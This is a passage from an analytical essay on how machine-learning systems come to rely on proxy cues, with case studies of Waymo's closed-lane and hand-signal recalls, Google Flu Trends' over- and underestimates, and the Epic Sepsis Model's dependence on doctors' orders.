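This makes the difference of less than 1% in driving performance look less reassuring. If the planner really chose its path based on whether it was approaching a stopped vehicle, and that judgement was so often wrong, it would probably drive noticeably worse. The concept values may carry a good deal of unlabelled information that the final step uses. There are also less worrying explanations. A value can rank scenes quite well and still have low precision at the threshold where the researchers counted it as a yes. And in DriveIRL, hand-written code supplies only drivable paths, so even mediocre scoring may lead to a decent choice. The results from other models make leakage in CW-Net plausible but do not establish it.

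Leakage is not always a fault. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real-world datasets usually lack labels for some of the concepts a task needs, so a model that uses only the labelled ones will often be too inaccurate to be practical. In a test on bird species with just 22 concepts, a strict model identified 48% of the birds correctly, while a model with extra, unnamed channels identified 73% and predicted the concepts almost as well. For each species, about four of the second model's five most heavily weighted inputs were also among the strict model's top five, so it seemed to use the named concepts in much the same way. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation is still useful.

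That seems right for a driver who wants a warning. It is less reassuring for finding a proxy cue, because an unexpected cue is likely to be in the unnamed part. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern that leakage may encourage shortcut learning, on the grounds that shortcuts are a problem for neural networks in general. The bird model also behaved well because of a special training term that rewarded correct answers when the researchers supplied the true concepts. Without that term, the overlap fell to about two inputs in five.

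If a model relies on what its concepts mean, its final answers should improve when researchers replace the predicted concept values with the true ones. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes this as an operational test of faithfulness. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that three types of model became more accurate with the true values, but a fourth became much less accurate because it had been deriving the answer from the exact concept values. For CW-Net, the equivalent test would be to supply the correct concepts for recorded scenes and check whether its chosen paths moved closer to those of the human drivers.

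Researchers could also set "approaching stopped vehicle" to zero at the spot where the cone had stood. If the planner then had the car drive on, that value was responsible for the stop. But such an edit changes a number inside the model, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* notes, and not the road, so it could not show what had raised the value. To find that out, someone would have to keep changing the scene, as the researchers did when they picked up the cone.

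## Robotaxis when police, road crews or a power cut change the road

In the cone test, the researchers controlled both the car and the track, so they could remove the cone and see what happened. Outsiders cannot do that with a commercial robotaxi. After a failure on a public road, they have to infer the cause from recall filings, regulators' orders and company statements, which tend to describe what the car did more fully than why.

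Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, had a series of such failures in 2025 and 2026. It carries passengers without a driver in 15 US metropolitan areas and had offered freeway trips in five of them, according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into freeway construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Road crews had planned these closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes under construction. Waymo gave these details in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The recall is a formal notice of a defect, which Waymo repairs by updating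 the software.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system. Waymo described the defect as giving too much weight to avoiding other dangers on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". This wording leaves open whether the fault on 18 May was a failure to recognise the closure or a bad trade-off, in which the car recognised it but entered anyway to avoid something else. Waymo left the form's space for the cause blank.

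Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events, began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway service on 25 June. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had entered a zone. Changing everything that might be at fault is a sensible way to make a car safer, but even if the incursions had stopped, nobody could have told from this which change had stopped them.

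*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass a "traffic break", in which Highway Patrol cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

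California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order applied to both the deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets but kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

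On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. It attributed the problem to "unusual circumstances" and was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). For now, Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways.

The June repair was incomplete, but Waymo may still have diagnosed the problem at the spring closures correctly. The autumn closures may have been different. The November recall also includes cars with the sixth-generation system, which the June recall did not cover.

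### Hand signals and dark traffic lights

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for intersections where a person directs traffic. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from the car. Rivers describes the defect as cars not staying stopped for police hand signals. This recall also covered 4,488 vehicles, but Waymo had finished the software update on 6 November, before it filed.

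A human driver who has seen an officer hold up a hand will normally wait even if a bus then blocks the view. The car evidently did not treat the instruction as still in force. This can be explained without a proxy cue, because the car lost sight of the officer, whose signal it was supposed to follow.

In December 2025 a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco, and large numbers of Waymo cars stopped in place (Maxwell, 2026, *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*). Maxwell's outlet, SFist, had earlier reported that cars at intersections were requesting confirmation from remote staff. If so, the cars had detected a problem and were waiting for a reply. ALVINN did nearly the opposite at the bridge, where it kept steering and gave no sign that the cue it relied on was gone.

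### What the record establishes

Waymo's June filing does not identify which parts of the system are learned, so it is uncertain whether a learned part failed. Self-driving cars generally use learned software to recognise objects, so a failure to recognise a construction zone probably involved a learned part. It is harder to guess whether the car's priorities were learned, because engineers can write rules that rank one hazard above another, or a planner can learn the ranking from recordings of human drivers.

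None of these documents shows that a car followed a proxy cue. Perhaps most closures in the training data began with a truck carrying a flashing arrow, and the cars learned to look for the arrow instead of the cones. Or perhaps they learned that a lane is open if its painted lines continue. Both explanations are guesses, like Fredkin's suggestion about the tank detector. Either would fit the seven cars in May, but so would several explanations that involve no proxy cue.

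Other people changed the road in most of these cases. Crews closed lanes, and police slowed traffic or directed it in place of the lights. But these count as outside changes only if they altered a proxy cue, and nobody has shown that they did. Cones, closure signs and hand signals are meant for drivers to obey, so we can't tell from a car's failure to respond to them whether it was relying on a proxy cue.

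A company can finish a repair without having found the cause. In December 2025 Waymo recalled cars that had stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes the defect and also mentions that it designed the system to avoid holding up priority vehicles. That design might make a car move off too early, but other faults could do the same. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair had failed. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the repair, so either the stated cause was incomplete or the repair did not fix it.

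### Waymo's safety record

Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. Potter gives these figures for Waymo's rides without a human driver. When CNN collected hundreds of reported incidents from police records, lawsuits, complaints and videos, Waymo replied that they were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. It also said it had cut the emergency calls it makes about passengers by more than half. It called the November freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents" and reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

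This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from a list of incidents that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. We can't calculate a failure rate from such a list without also knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. If the crash figures are right, a passenger may well be safer in a Waymo than with a typical driver.

The figures are much less informative about closed lanes. They average over all of Waymo's driving, and construction zones are such a small part of it that a serious fault there would hardly change them. Pomerleau made a similar point about bridges. The absence of collisions in the 11 autumn incidents is also weak evidence. Even if each incursion independently had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 11. The risk was probably far lower than that, but 11 incidents are too few to establish it. The people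 most exposed to the risk are road workers, who never chose to ride in the car.

### Four other explanations

Journalists often suggest that these failures come from a missing rule. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) says the cars keep meeting situations that "they have no script to handle". Strictly, a missing rule means that the car correctly detects the cones or the officer but has no instruction for what to do next. The collision at the hand-directed intersection could be an example, if nobody had specified how long the car should keep following an officer's signal after the officer disappears from view.

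The learned parts of the system may also give unreliable answers about scenes unlike any in their training data. Traffic breaks may be one example. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused by one after moving to California, but slowing down anyway because a police car was swerving ahead with its lights on. A person can use general knowledge to work out the purpose of an unfamiliar manoeuvre, but a planner trained on ordinary traffic might treat the police car as a slow vehicle to overtake.

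Out-of-date maps are a better explanation for the Phoenix events than for the others, because the crews had planned those closures and someone could have sent the cars that information. Waymo's remedy included operational changes to identify planned construction zones, so the company evidently thought such information would help. But a map error alone does not explain why the cars also missed the closure signs.

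The fourth possibility is that there are too few remote staff. This fits the power cut best, since a citywide failure would make many cars request help at once. As an invented example, suppose 20 staff can each answer one request a minute. At 10 requests a minute, the cars hardly wait, but at 60 the queue grows by 40 a minute and reaches 600 cars after 15 minutes, even though each car has correctly detected the dark lights. More training data about dark lights might shorten the queue by reducing requests, but so would hiring more staff or adding a simple rule to treat the junction as a four-way stop.

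These explanations can overlap with each other and with reliance on a proxy cue. If a planner was trained on recordings in which the map almost always agreed with the road, it might have learned to follow the map instead of the cones. The map would then be the proxy cue, and the road crew would have made it out of date by closing the lane.

### What a regulator would have to request

Potter reports that the DMV wants proof, before freeways reopen to Waymo, that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That is a reasonable condition for a permit, but a car that depends on a proxy cue could meet it if the cue was present in the tests. To find the cause of the earlier failures, the regulator would need logs from each one showing what the car detected, what its map contained, which paths it considered, any requests to remote staff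 and how long each answer took.

The regulator would also need records of similar closures that the cars handled correctly. In its school-bus investigation, NHTSA asked Waymo about every allegation it knew of that a car had passed a bus at any of several stages of loading. A request like that is good for finding failures, but the regulator would need to compare failures with successes to learn which features of the scene made the difference. NHTSA's definition of traffic control devices in the same request is broad enough to be useful here, since it covers signs, signals, markings and the devices that channel traffic.

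Logs can support several explanations, so the regulator should then ask for replays, in which engineers rerun the car's software on the recorded scene with one thing changed. Each explanation predicts a different result. The engineers must use the software version from the day of the incident, which Waymo may since have replaced across the fleet.

| Explanation | What the records would show | What should prevent the failure in a replay |
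| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing rule | The car detected the closure or officer correctly, but no instruction applied | Adding the rule |
| Out-of-date map | The map listed the lane as open | Correcting the map |
| Too few remote staff | The car asked for help and waited | Supplying a prompt answer |
| Situation absent from training | The training data contained few or no similar scenes | Retraining on such scenes |
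| Proxy cue | The training data contained many similar scenes, nearly all with the cue | Restoring the cue and changing nothing else |

In the invented case of the flashing arrow, engineers would add an arrow truck to the recording of each incursion and replay it. Suppose the car then stayed out of the closed lane in 9 of 11 replays. That would suggest the car relies on the arrow, but any large vehicle might have had the same effect, so the engineers would need to repeat the replays with an ordinary truck in the same place. If the car then stayed out in only 2 of 11, the arrow was probably the reason. For the reverse test, they would remove the arrow from closures the car had handled correctly, leave the cones in place, and see whether the car drove in.

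## Google Flu Trends after Google changed its search engine

Google launched Google Flu Trends in November 2008 to estimate how much flu there was in the United States from people's Google searches. Anyone could compare its weekly estimates with official figures published a week or two later, so it left a fuller public record than the Waymo failures did. It failed twice, first by estimating too little flu and then by estimating too much, and a change to Google's own search engine probably caused the second failure.

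The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Doctors report what share of their patients' visits is for flu-like illness, and the CDC publishes the results one or two weeks later. Google could count searches within about a day, and it used the counts as a proxy cue for the intended signal, the illness. Unlike Pomerleau, who had not known that his network was using grass, Google's developers chose to rely on searches, though they used a program to select which ones.

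### Choosing 45 searches from 50 million

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*, describe how the program worked. It started with the 50 million most common searches in the United States and calculated each one's weekly share of all searches in each of nine regions. The CDC had usable figures for 128 weeks, which gave 1,152 data points across the nine regions. The CDC published no figures outside the flu season, so those weeks were not used in the fitting.

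The program tested each search by itself to see how closely it followed the CDC's figures, and ranked all 50 million by their average correlation across the regions. (A correlation of 1 means that two series rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means no such relationship.) Then it added the top searches together, best first, and found that the first 45 gave the most accurate estimates for weeks it had held back. If Q is the combined share of those 45 searches and P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness, the model was

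$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{Q}{1-Q}$$

apart from random error, with the two β values fitted to the 1,152 points. On 42 later weeks that had played no part in the selection, its estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures.

With so many candidates, some will match by luck. Suppose the flu record amounted to 20 independent ups and downs. A search unrelated to flu would have about a one in a million chance of matching all 20, so about 48 out of 50 million such searches would match perfectly. The data had far fewer than 1,152 independent points, because flu in one week is much like flu in the next, the nine regions have their flu seasons at roughly the same time, and the data covered only four winters. If all 1,152 points had been independent, lucky matches this good would almost never happen. Requiring a search to fit all nine regions gave some protection,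 but only where the regions differed.

Other searches matched flu because both rise every winter. The top 100 included searches about high school basketball, and "oscar nominations" was number 81. Testing on a held-back winter only confirms such matches. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, write that the developers weeded out terms like these and should have taken the need to do so as a warning. Ginsberg and colleagues describe a more automatic process, in which the basketball searches fell below the cut-off at 45. In either case, removing the obviously irrelevant searches does not solve the problem, because a search that looks relevant, such as one for bronchitis, could also be following winter.

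### The pandemic that began in spring

In April 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. Google Flu Trends missed the first wave. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) found that flu-like illness peaked at 2.7% of doctor visits nationally that spring, while Google's estimate peaked at 1.5%. In New York City, flu-like illness reached 14.3% of emergency department visits, while Google's estimate for the state was 1.4%.

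Lazer and colleagues conclude that the first version was "part flu detector, part winter detector". The best evidence for this is in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), an evaluation by staff of Google and the CDC. By volume, 48% of the searches in the first version were about complications of flu, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and only 8% were about flu symptoms. During the pandemic, people searched for bronchitis and pneumonia less than expected for the amount of flu, while searches for "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely.

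So the model depended mostly on searches that accompany an ordinary winter's flu. The season may not fully explain the low estimates, because the first version also underestimated flu in the autumn wave. Cook and colleagues suggest that worried people with mild symptoms may have been quicker to see a doctor in the spring, which would raise the official figure even if flu had not increased. A virus arrived out of season and sick people searched differently, which was a distribution shift but not clearly an outside change.

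Google replaced the model in September 2009 with a version that used about 160 searches, most of them about symptoms. For the first wave of the pandemic, the new version's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures, compared with 0.29 for the old version. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the new version's training data included those weeks.

Olson and colleagues also object to judging such a system by correlation, because an estimate that is always double the true figure still has a correlation of 1 with it. The new version showed this problem in the 2012–13 season, when its estimates closely followed the shape of the official figures, but its figure for the season's flu activity above the normal baseline was 2.7 times the official one.

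### Two years of high readings

Between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, Google Flu Trends overestimated flu levels in 100 of 108 weeks. Lazer and colleagues report that its estimates were more than 50% too high in the 2011–12 season, and in February 2013 Nature reported that its estimate was more than double the CDC's. Olson and colleagues put that winter's peak at 10.6% in Google's estimates and 6.1% in the official data, which is less than double. But Google's peak came three weeks after the official one, so the gap in a single week could be wider than the gap between the peaks.

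Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search engine were probably the main cause. In June 2011 Google reported that it had started suggesting additional searches, so someone who looked up flu might see a suggestion to search for flu treatments. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough" would return possible diagnoses, which could prompt people to look up how to tell a cold from flu.

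For example, suppose 1,000 people with flu each make one search that the model counts. After the change, 600 of them also click on a suggested search that it counts. The model now counts 1,600 searches from the same 1,000 people. It learned the relationship between searches and illness before the suggestions existed, so the extra 600 searches raise its estimate of flu.

The researchers looked for evidence with Google Correlate, a public tool that found searches whose popularity followed any series of numbers a user supplied. They compared the searches that matched Google's flu estimates with those that matched the CDC's figures. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, closely followed the errors in Google's estimates. The two changes would be expected to increase both kinds of search.

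The timing fits the suggestions better than the diagnoses. The high readings began about two months after Google announced the suggestions but six months before it announced the diagnoses, so the diagnoses can only have added to an existing error. Google was also changing its search engine constantly. Its official blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone, so it is easy to find a change that roughly coincides with the start of an error.

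Google made these changes to improve search. Lazer and colleagues call this "blue team" dynamics, in which a service provider alters the data by changing its product. They use "red team" dynamics for cases where users manipulate the data for their own ends, as when political campaigns try to make a candidate trend on Twitter because they know journalists are watching. Lazer and colleagues saw no sign of manipulation in the flu data.

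This distinction affects what a developer can do. Manipulators have a reason to hide, and publishing the list of searches would help them. A provider usually has no reason to hide its changes, and its staff could warn the people who use the data, just as a hospital's records department could announce that it was renaming or replacing a data field. The search engineers and the flu team both worked at Google.

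### News coverage as a rival explanation

The most common explanation at the time was that heavy news coverage of a bad flu season makes healthy people search for flu. Ginsberg and colleagues had warned before the first failure that panic among healthy people could inflate the estimates, and Olson and colleagues thought searches driven by media coverage might have caused the high estimates in 2012–13.

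News can change what people search for. In *Search Interest in Alleged COVID-19 Treatments During the Pandemic*, Ricotta, Lawler and colleagues (2026) compared daily news coverage of three drugs with searches for them in each US state. On days with some searching, a standard increase in coverage was associated with 13% to 21% more searching, depending on the drug.

Lazer and colleagues reply that a panic in one winter cannot explain more than two years of high readings. This is a strong point, because the 108 weeks include two summers, when there is normally little news about flu. They also argue that the 2009 version had performed well during earlier scares, over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This argument is less convincing, since the model's training data covered the first scare and the opening months of the second, and its searches were chosen partly because they fit those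 periods. Cook and colleagues also left the two weeks of heaviest swine flu coverage out of their accuracy figures.

Both explanations could be true, since Google's changes could have caused a lasting overestimate that news coverage pushed higher in the winter of 2012–13. Google never published the list of the model's searches, so it is hard to say more. Lazer and colleagues could not reproduce the model, and Google Correlate returned none of the sample searches Google had released. The link to the search engine is therefore an inference from timing and related searches.

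Google could have withheld the suggestions from a random group of users for a few weeks to test their effect on the searches the model counted. News coverage would have affected both groups equally, so if the other users had made more of these searches, the difference would have measured how much the suggestions inflated the count.

### Correcting the estimate with late official figures

Google could have largely avoided the errors even without knowing their cause. Lazer and colleagues compared three ways of estimating current flu levels by their mean absolute error, the average size of the miss in either direction. Google Flu Trends had an error of 0.486, while a simple projection from the CDC's older figures and the time of year, which used no search data, had an error of 0.311. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, 25% lower than the projection alone. The search data therefore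 still contained useful information about flu, although it gave a poor estimate of flu levels by itself.

The combined model is an example of recalibration, in which developers repeatedly correct a system's output using reliable figures that arrive late. In simplified form, with official figures that are two weeks old, it is

$$\hat{y}_t = a + b\,g_t + c\,y_{t-2} + d\,(g_{t-2} - y_{t-2}) + s_t$$

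Here g is Google's estimate, y is the official figure, s is an adjustment for the time of year, and past data determine a, b, c and d. The term in brackets is the error in Google's estimate from two weeks ago. Suppose Google's estimate that week was 4% and the official figure was 2%. If this week's estimate is 6%, the crudest correction subtracts the old error of two points and gives 4%. If the true figure is 3%, the correction removes two of the three points of error.

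Recalibration worked because one week's error helped to predict the next week's, and the size of the error also varied with the time of year. It would have helped less in the first weeks of the 2009 pandemic, before official figures revealed the new error. It also needs the official system to keep running, so searches can supplement doctors' reports but cannot replace them.

Google revised the model in October 2013. The same critics examined the 2013–14 season in a follow-up, *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*. In 2014 Google switched to a version that took in CDC figures as the season went on, and in 2015 it stopped publishing estimates. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the project ended quietly after several failed attempts to save it, and that the exact causes of the failure remain unknown.

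### Tracking disease when search engines answer with AI text

Researchers still use search data to track disease, usually together with official figures. *A Deep Learning Framework for Using Search Engine Data* combines official figures with search counts from the Chinese search engine Baidu to predict flu up to two weeks ahead. In *Integrating Spatiotemporal Features in LSTM for Spatially Informed COVID-19 Hospitalization Forecasting* (2025), search data slightly improved forecasts while hospitalisations were rising but made them worse at the peak and during the decline, and the researchers left it out of their final models.

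Choosing the searches more carefully seems to help. In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) sorted 42 flu-related searches into three groups by how their popularity had changed during the 2009 pandemic. One group of nine followed cases most closely, while another followed news coverage. They then used each group to estimate flu in later seasons. In five of six seasons, the group of nine gave better estimates than more than 90% of random sets of nine searches. A pandemic outside the usual flu season helps distinguish searches that follow flu from searches that follow winter, which the original four winters of data could not do.

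Their flu data end in 2019 and their Covid data in May 2023, so the results do not show whether the method works now that search engines answer many questions with AI-written text. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025. The share of Covid queries that got an AI answer rose from 1% to 66%. Since the queries were identical, the increase came from Google and not from its users. This change was probably bigger than the suggestions of 2011.

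People are also moving some of their questions elsewhere. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) followed US households that started using ChatGPT. Their searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose briefly, then fell by about 39% of the earlier average after 20 to 30 weeks. The fall may not be due to ChatGPT's own web search. When OpenAI opened that feature to people without accounts, the researchers found no detectable overall change in conventional searching among existing users.

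Google Flu Trends used each search's share of all searches, so a 39% drop in searching would not affect its estimate if every kind of search fell equally. The estimate would be too low if health questions moved to chatbots faster than other searches did, or if an AI answer removed the need for a second search. In 2011, by contrast, it was too high. Changes in how people word their searches could also affect the estimate, because the original system counted "indications of flu" and "flu indications" as different searches.

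None of these studies measured how AI answers affect estimates of disease, but researchers could do so by comparing a country where Google had introduced AI answers with one where it had not. In 2025 Aral and colleagues got AI answers to more than 55% of their queries in Switzerland and to none in France. Researchers could fit a search-based flu model for each country to data from before the change and see whether its errors then grew in Switzerland but not in France.

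## A sepsis alarm that followed doctors' suspicions

Google Flu Trends estimated how many people were ill from the searches people made in response to illness. A hospital alarm can similarly rely on how doctors respond to a patient's illness, because the patient's electronic record includes the staff's orders as well as temperature and blood results. The best-documented example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used.

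Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. It affects 1.7 million adults a year, according to *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Fever, a high heart rate and a low white blood cell count are common signs, but they can also point to other conditions. Patients do better with early antibiotics and fluids, so hospitals want a warning before staff notice the problem.

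### How a doctor's order can raise the score

The model's maker, Epic Systems, also sells the records software it runs on. The first version is a penalised logistic regression. It multiplies each item from the record by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

The x's are items such as age, a laboratory result or a drug order, and the b's are weights fitted to past cases. "Penalised" means that training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for large weights, so an item gets a large weight only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The penalty makes the model less likely to fit chance patterns in the data, but it does not protect against a proxy cue, because such a cue does improve the predictions. The model calculates a score between 0 and 100 every 20 minutes. Epic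 suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

In an invented example, a patient's total is −4, which gives a probability of 1.8%. A fever adds 1 to the total and raises the probability to 4.7%. A doctor notices that the patient seems confused and orders an antibiotic. The order adds 2 and raises the probability to 27%, though nothing in the patient's body has changed since the previous calculation. If the hospital set its alert at 10%, the alarm would go off just after the doctor had acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

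Researchers call this label leakage, meaning that information about the answer gets into a model's inputs because somebody has already worked out the answer. (This differs from the leakage in concept layers.) Here the intended signal is sepsis developing in the patient, and the proxy cue is the doctor's order.

Epic's choice of labels probably made this worse. Epic trained the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan doctor who helped evaluate the model, said that Epic identified the cases from billing codes (Malcom, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Epic set the onset of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. A model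 trained this way learns to predict when clinicians will recognise sepsis, and its training doesn't reward finding cases they miss.

### Stopping the clock before treatment

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model's scores contained any information that doctors did not already have. They studied 77,582 adult hospitalisations at Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. The hospital had recorded the time of each score, so the researchers could choose which scores to count.

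They made three main comparisons. The first used every score up to discharge, and the second used only scores from before the patient met the official criteria for sepsis. The third moved that cutoff to the first sign that somebody was already treating or investigating sepsis, if that sign came earlier. Four kinds of order counted as a sign: antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test that tries to grow bacteria from the patient's blood) and a measurement of lactate, a substance that can build up in the blood during sepsis.

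| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before doctors acted, the model did no better than picking patients at random. About 5% of its alerts were correct, the same as the share of all the patients who had sepsis.

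Suppose a doctor orders blood cultures at 2:00 and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 2:46. The model's score is 3 at 1:40 and 8 at 2:20. The usual test counts the 8 as an early warning, because it came 26 minutes before the criteria were met. The time cut counts only the 3, because it came before the order. If the model had been following patients' conditions, it should still have ranked many septic patients above the others before doctors ordered cultures. The method needs only stored scores and the times of orders, so outsiders can use it to audit the model without knowing its formula.

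In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of the four orders came before the criteria were met, so in the usual test the model could often have relied on signs of doctors' suspicions. AUROC was 0.61 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the order for fluids, but 0.53 when they counted only those made before the order for blood cultures, which doctors tend to place when they strongly suspect sepsis. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* that some of the model's data probably "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion".

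### Less suspicion or just less data

An earlier cutoff removes the doctor's order, but it also removes everything the hospital later learned about the patient, whereas picking up the traffic cone left the rest of the test track as it was. The records of patients with sepsis contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria for sepsis. Any model might do worse with so much less information.

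Kamran and colleagues first addressed this by dividing the patients with sepsis into five groups by how many orders their records held when treatment began. In every group, the model did worse on predictions made before treatment than on those made before the criteria were met, so the drop in performance was not confined to patients with nearly empty records. But the gap narrowed as the number of orders rose, which suggests that a lack of data was part of the cause. Each patient also had more data by the time the criteria were met, so the grouping did not fully separate the two explanations.

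Their second answer was to build a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 before the criteria were met to 0.51 before treatment, while Epic's fell by 0.15. If the comparison model's fall shows the effect of predicting earlier, then that effect explains about three-fifths of the fall in Epic's AUROC, leaving 0.06 to be explained by its dependence on orders. This may understate the dependence, since nursing scores can also reflect a nurse's suspicion.

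The figure of 0.47 may also slightly understate the model's performance. The researchers gave each hospitalisation its highest score, because a real alarm goes off the first time the score passes the threshold. But patients without sepsis have no sepsis time at which to stop counting scores. Their median stay was 86 hours, long enough for 258 scores, while patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, long enough for 15. The extra scores gave patients without sepsis more chances of a high one, which would lower the AUROC of both models, and lower it further as the cut moved earlier.

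So the study is strong evidence that the first version gave Michigan's doctors almost no early warning, and moderate evidence that it depended on their orders. A cleaner test would delete one order from a record, keep everything else and recalculate the score for the same moment. In a logistic regression, this only means leaving out one term of the sum. Epic told Fierce Healthcare that customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*), so a hospital could have run this test itself.

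### Other tests of the first version

Singh and others at Michigan had already found that the model performed poorly. Their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 38,455 hospitalisations and reported an AUROC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model sent alerts for 18% of hospitalisations but still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. An alarm is most useful for patients with sepsis who have not received timely antibiotics, and the model flagged only 183 such patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

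Epic told Fierce Healthcare that the hospital had not tuned the model and that its threshold was low, which suits a team that wants to check many patients. When a later study found the alerts slow, the company told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that the researchers had used a threshold several points higher than most hospitals did. Both replies are reasonable about alerts, since a low threshold gives more false alarms and a high one gives later warnings, but neither explains a poor AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold. Singh accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and said the disagreement was about how to define sepsis and its onset.

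Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston during 2023. In 2,253 of these visits, the patient had sepsis and staff saw an alert. Half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The alert appeared only when somebody opened the patient's chart, so the display, rather than the score, may have caused some of the delay. The paper also gives a sensitivity of 14.7% for sepsis within six hours of an alert, but this figure is less secure because it rests on 550 correctly flagged cases, while the timing analysis counts 1,126.

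### Covid-19 and the alerts that Michigan switched off

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) checked the nurses' claim by counting alerts at Michigan and three other health systems before and after each system's first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

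Part of that rise occurred because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. If only patients without alerts had left, the same 953 daily alerts would have come from 14% of those who remained. But daily alerts actually rose 43%, to 1,363, so the patients in hospital were also setting off more alerts.

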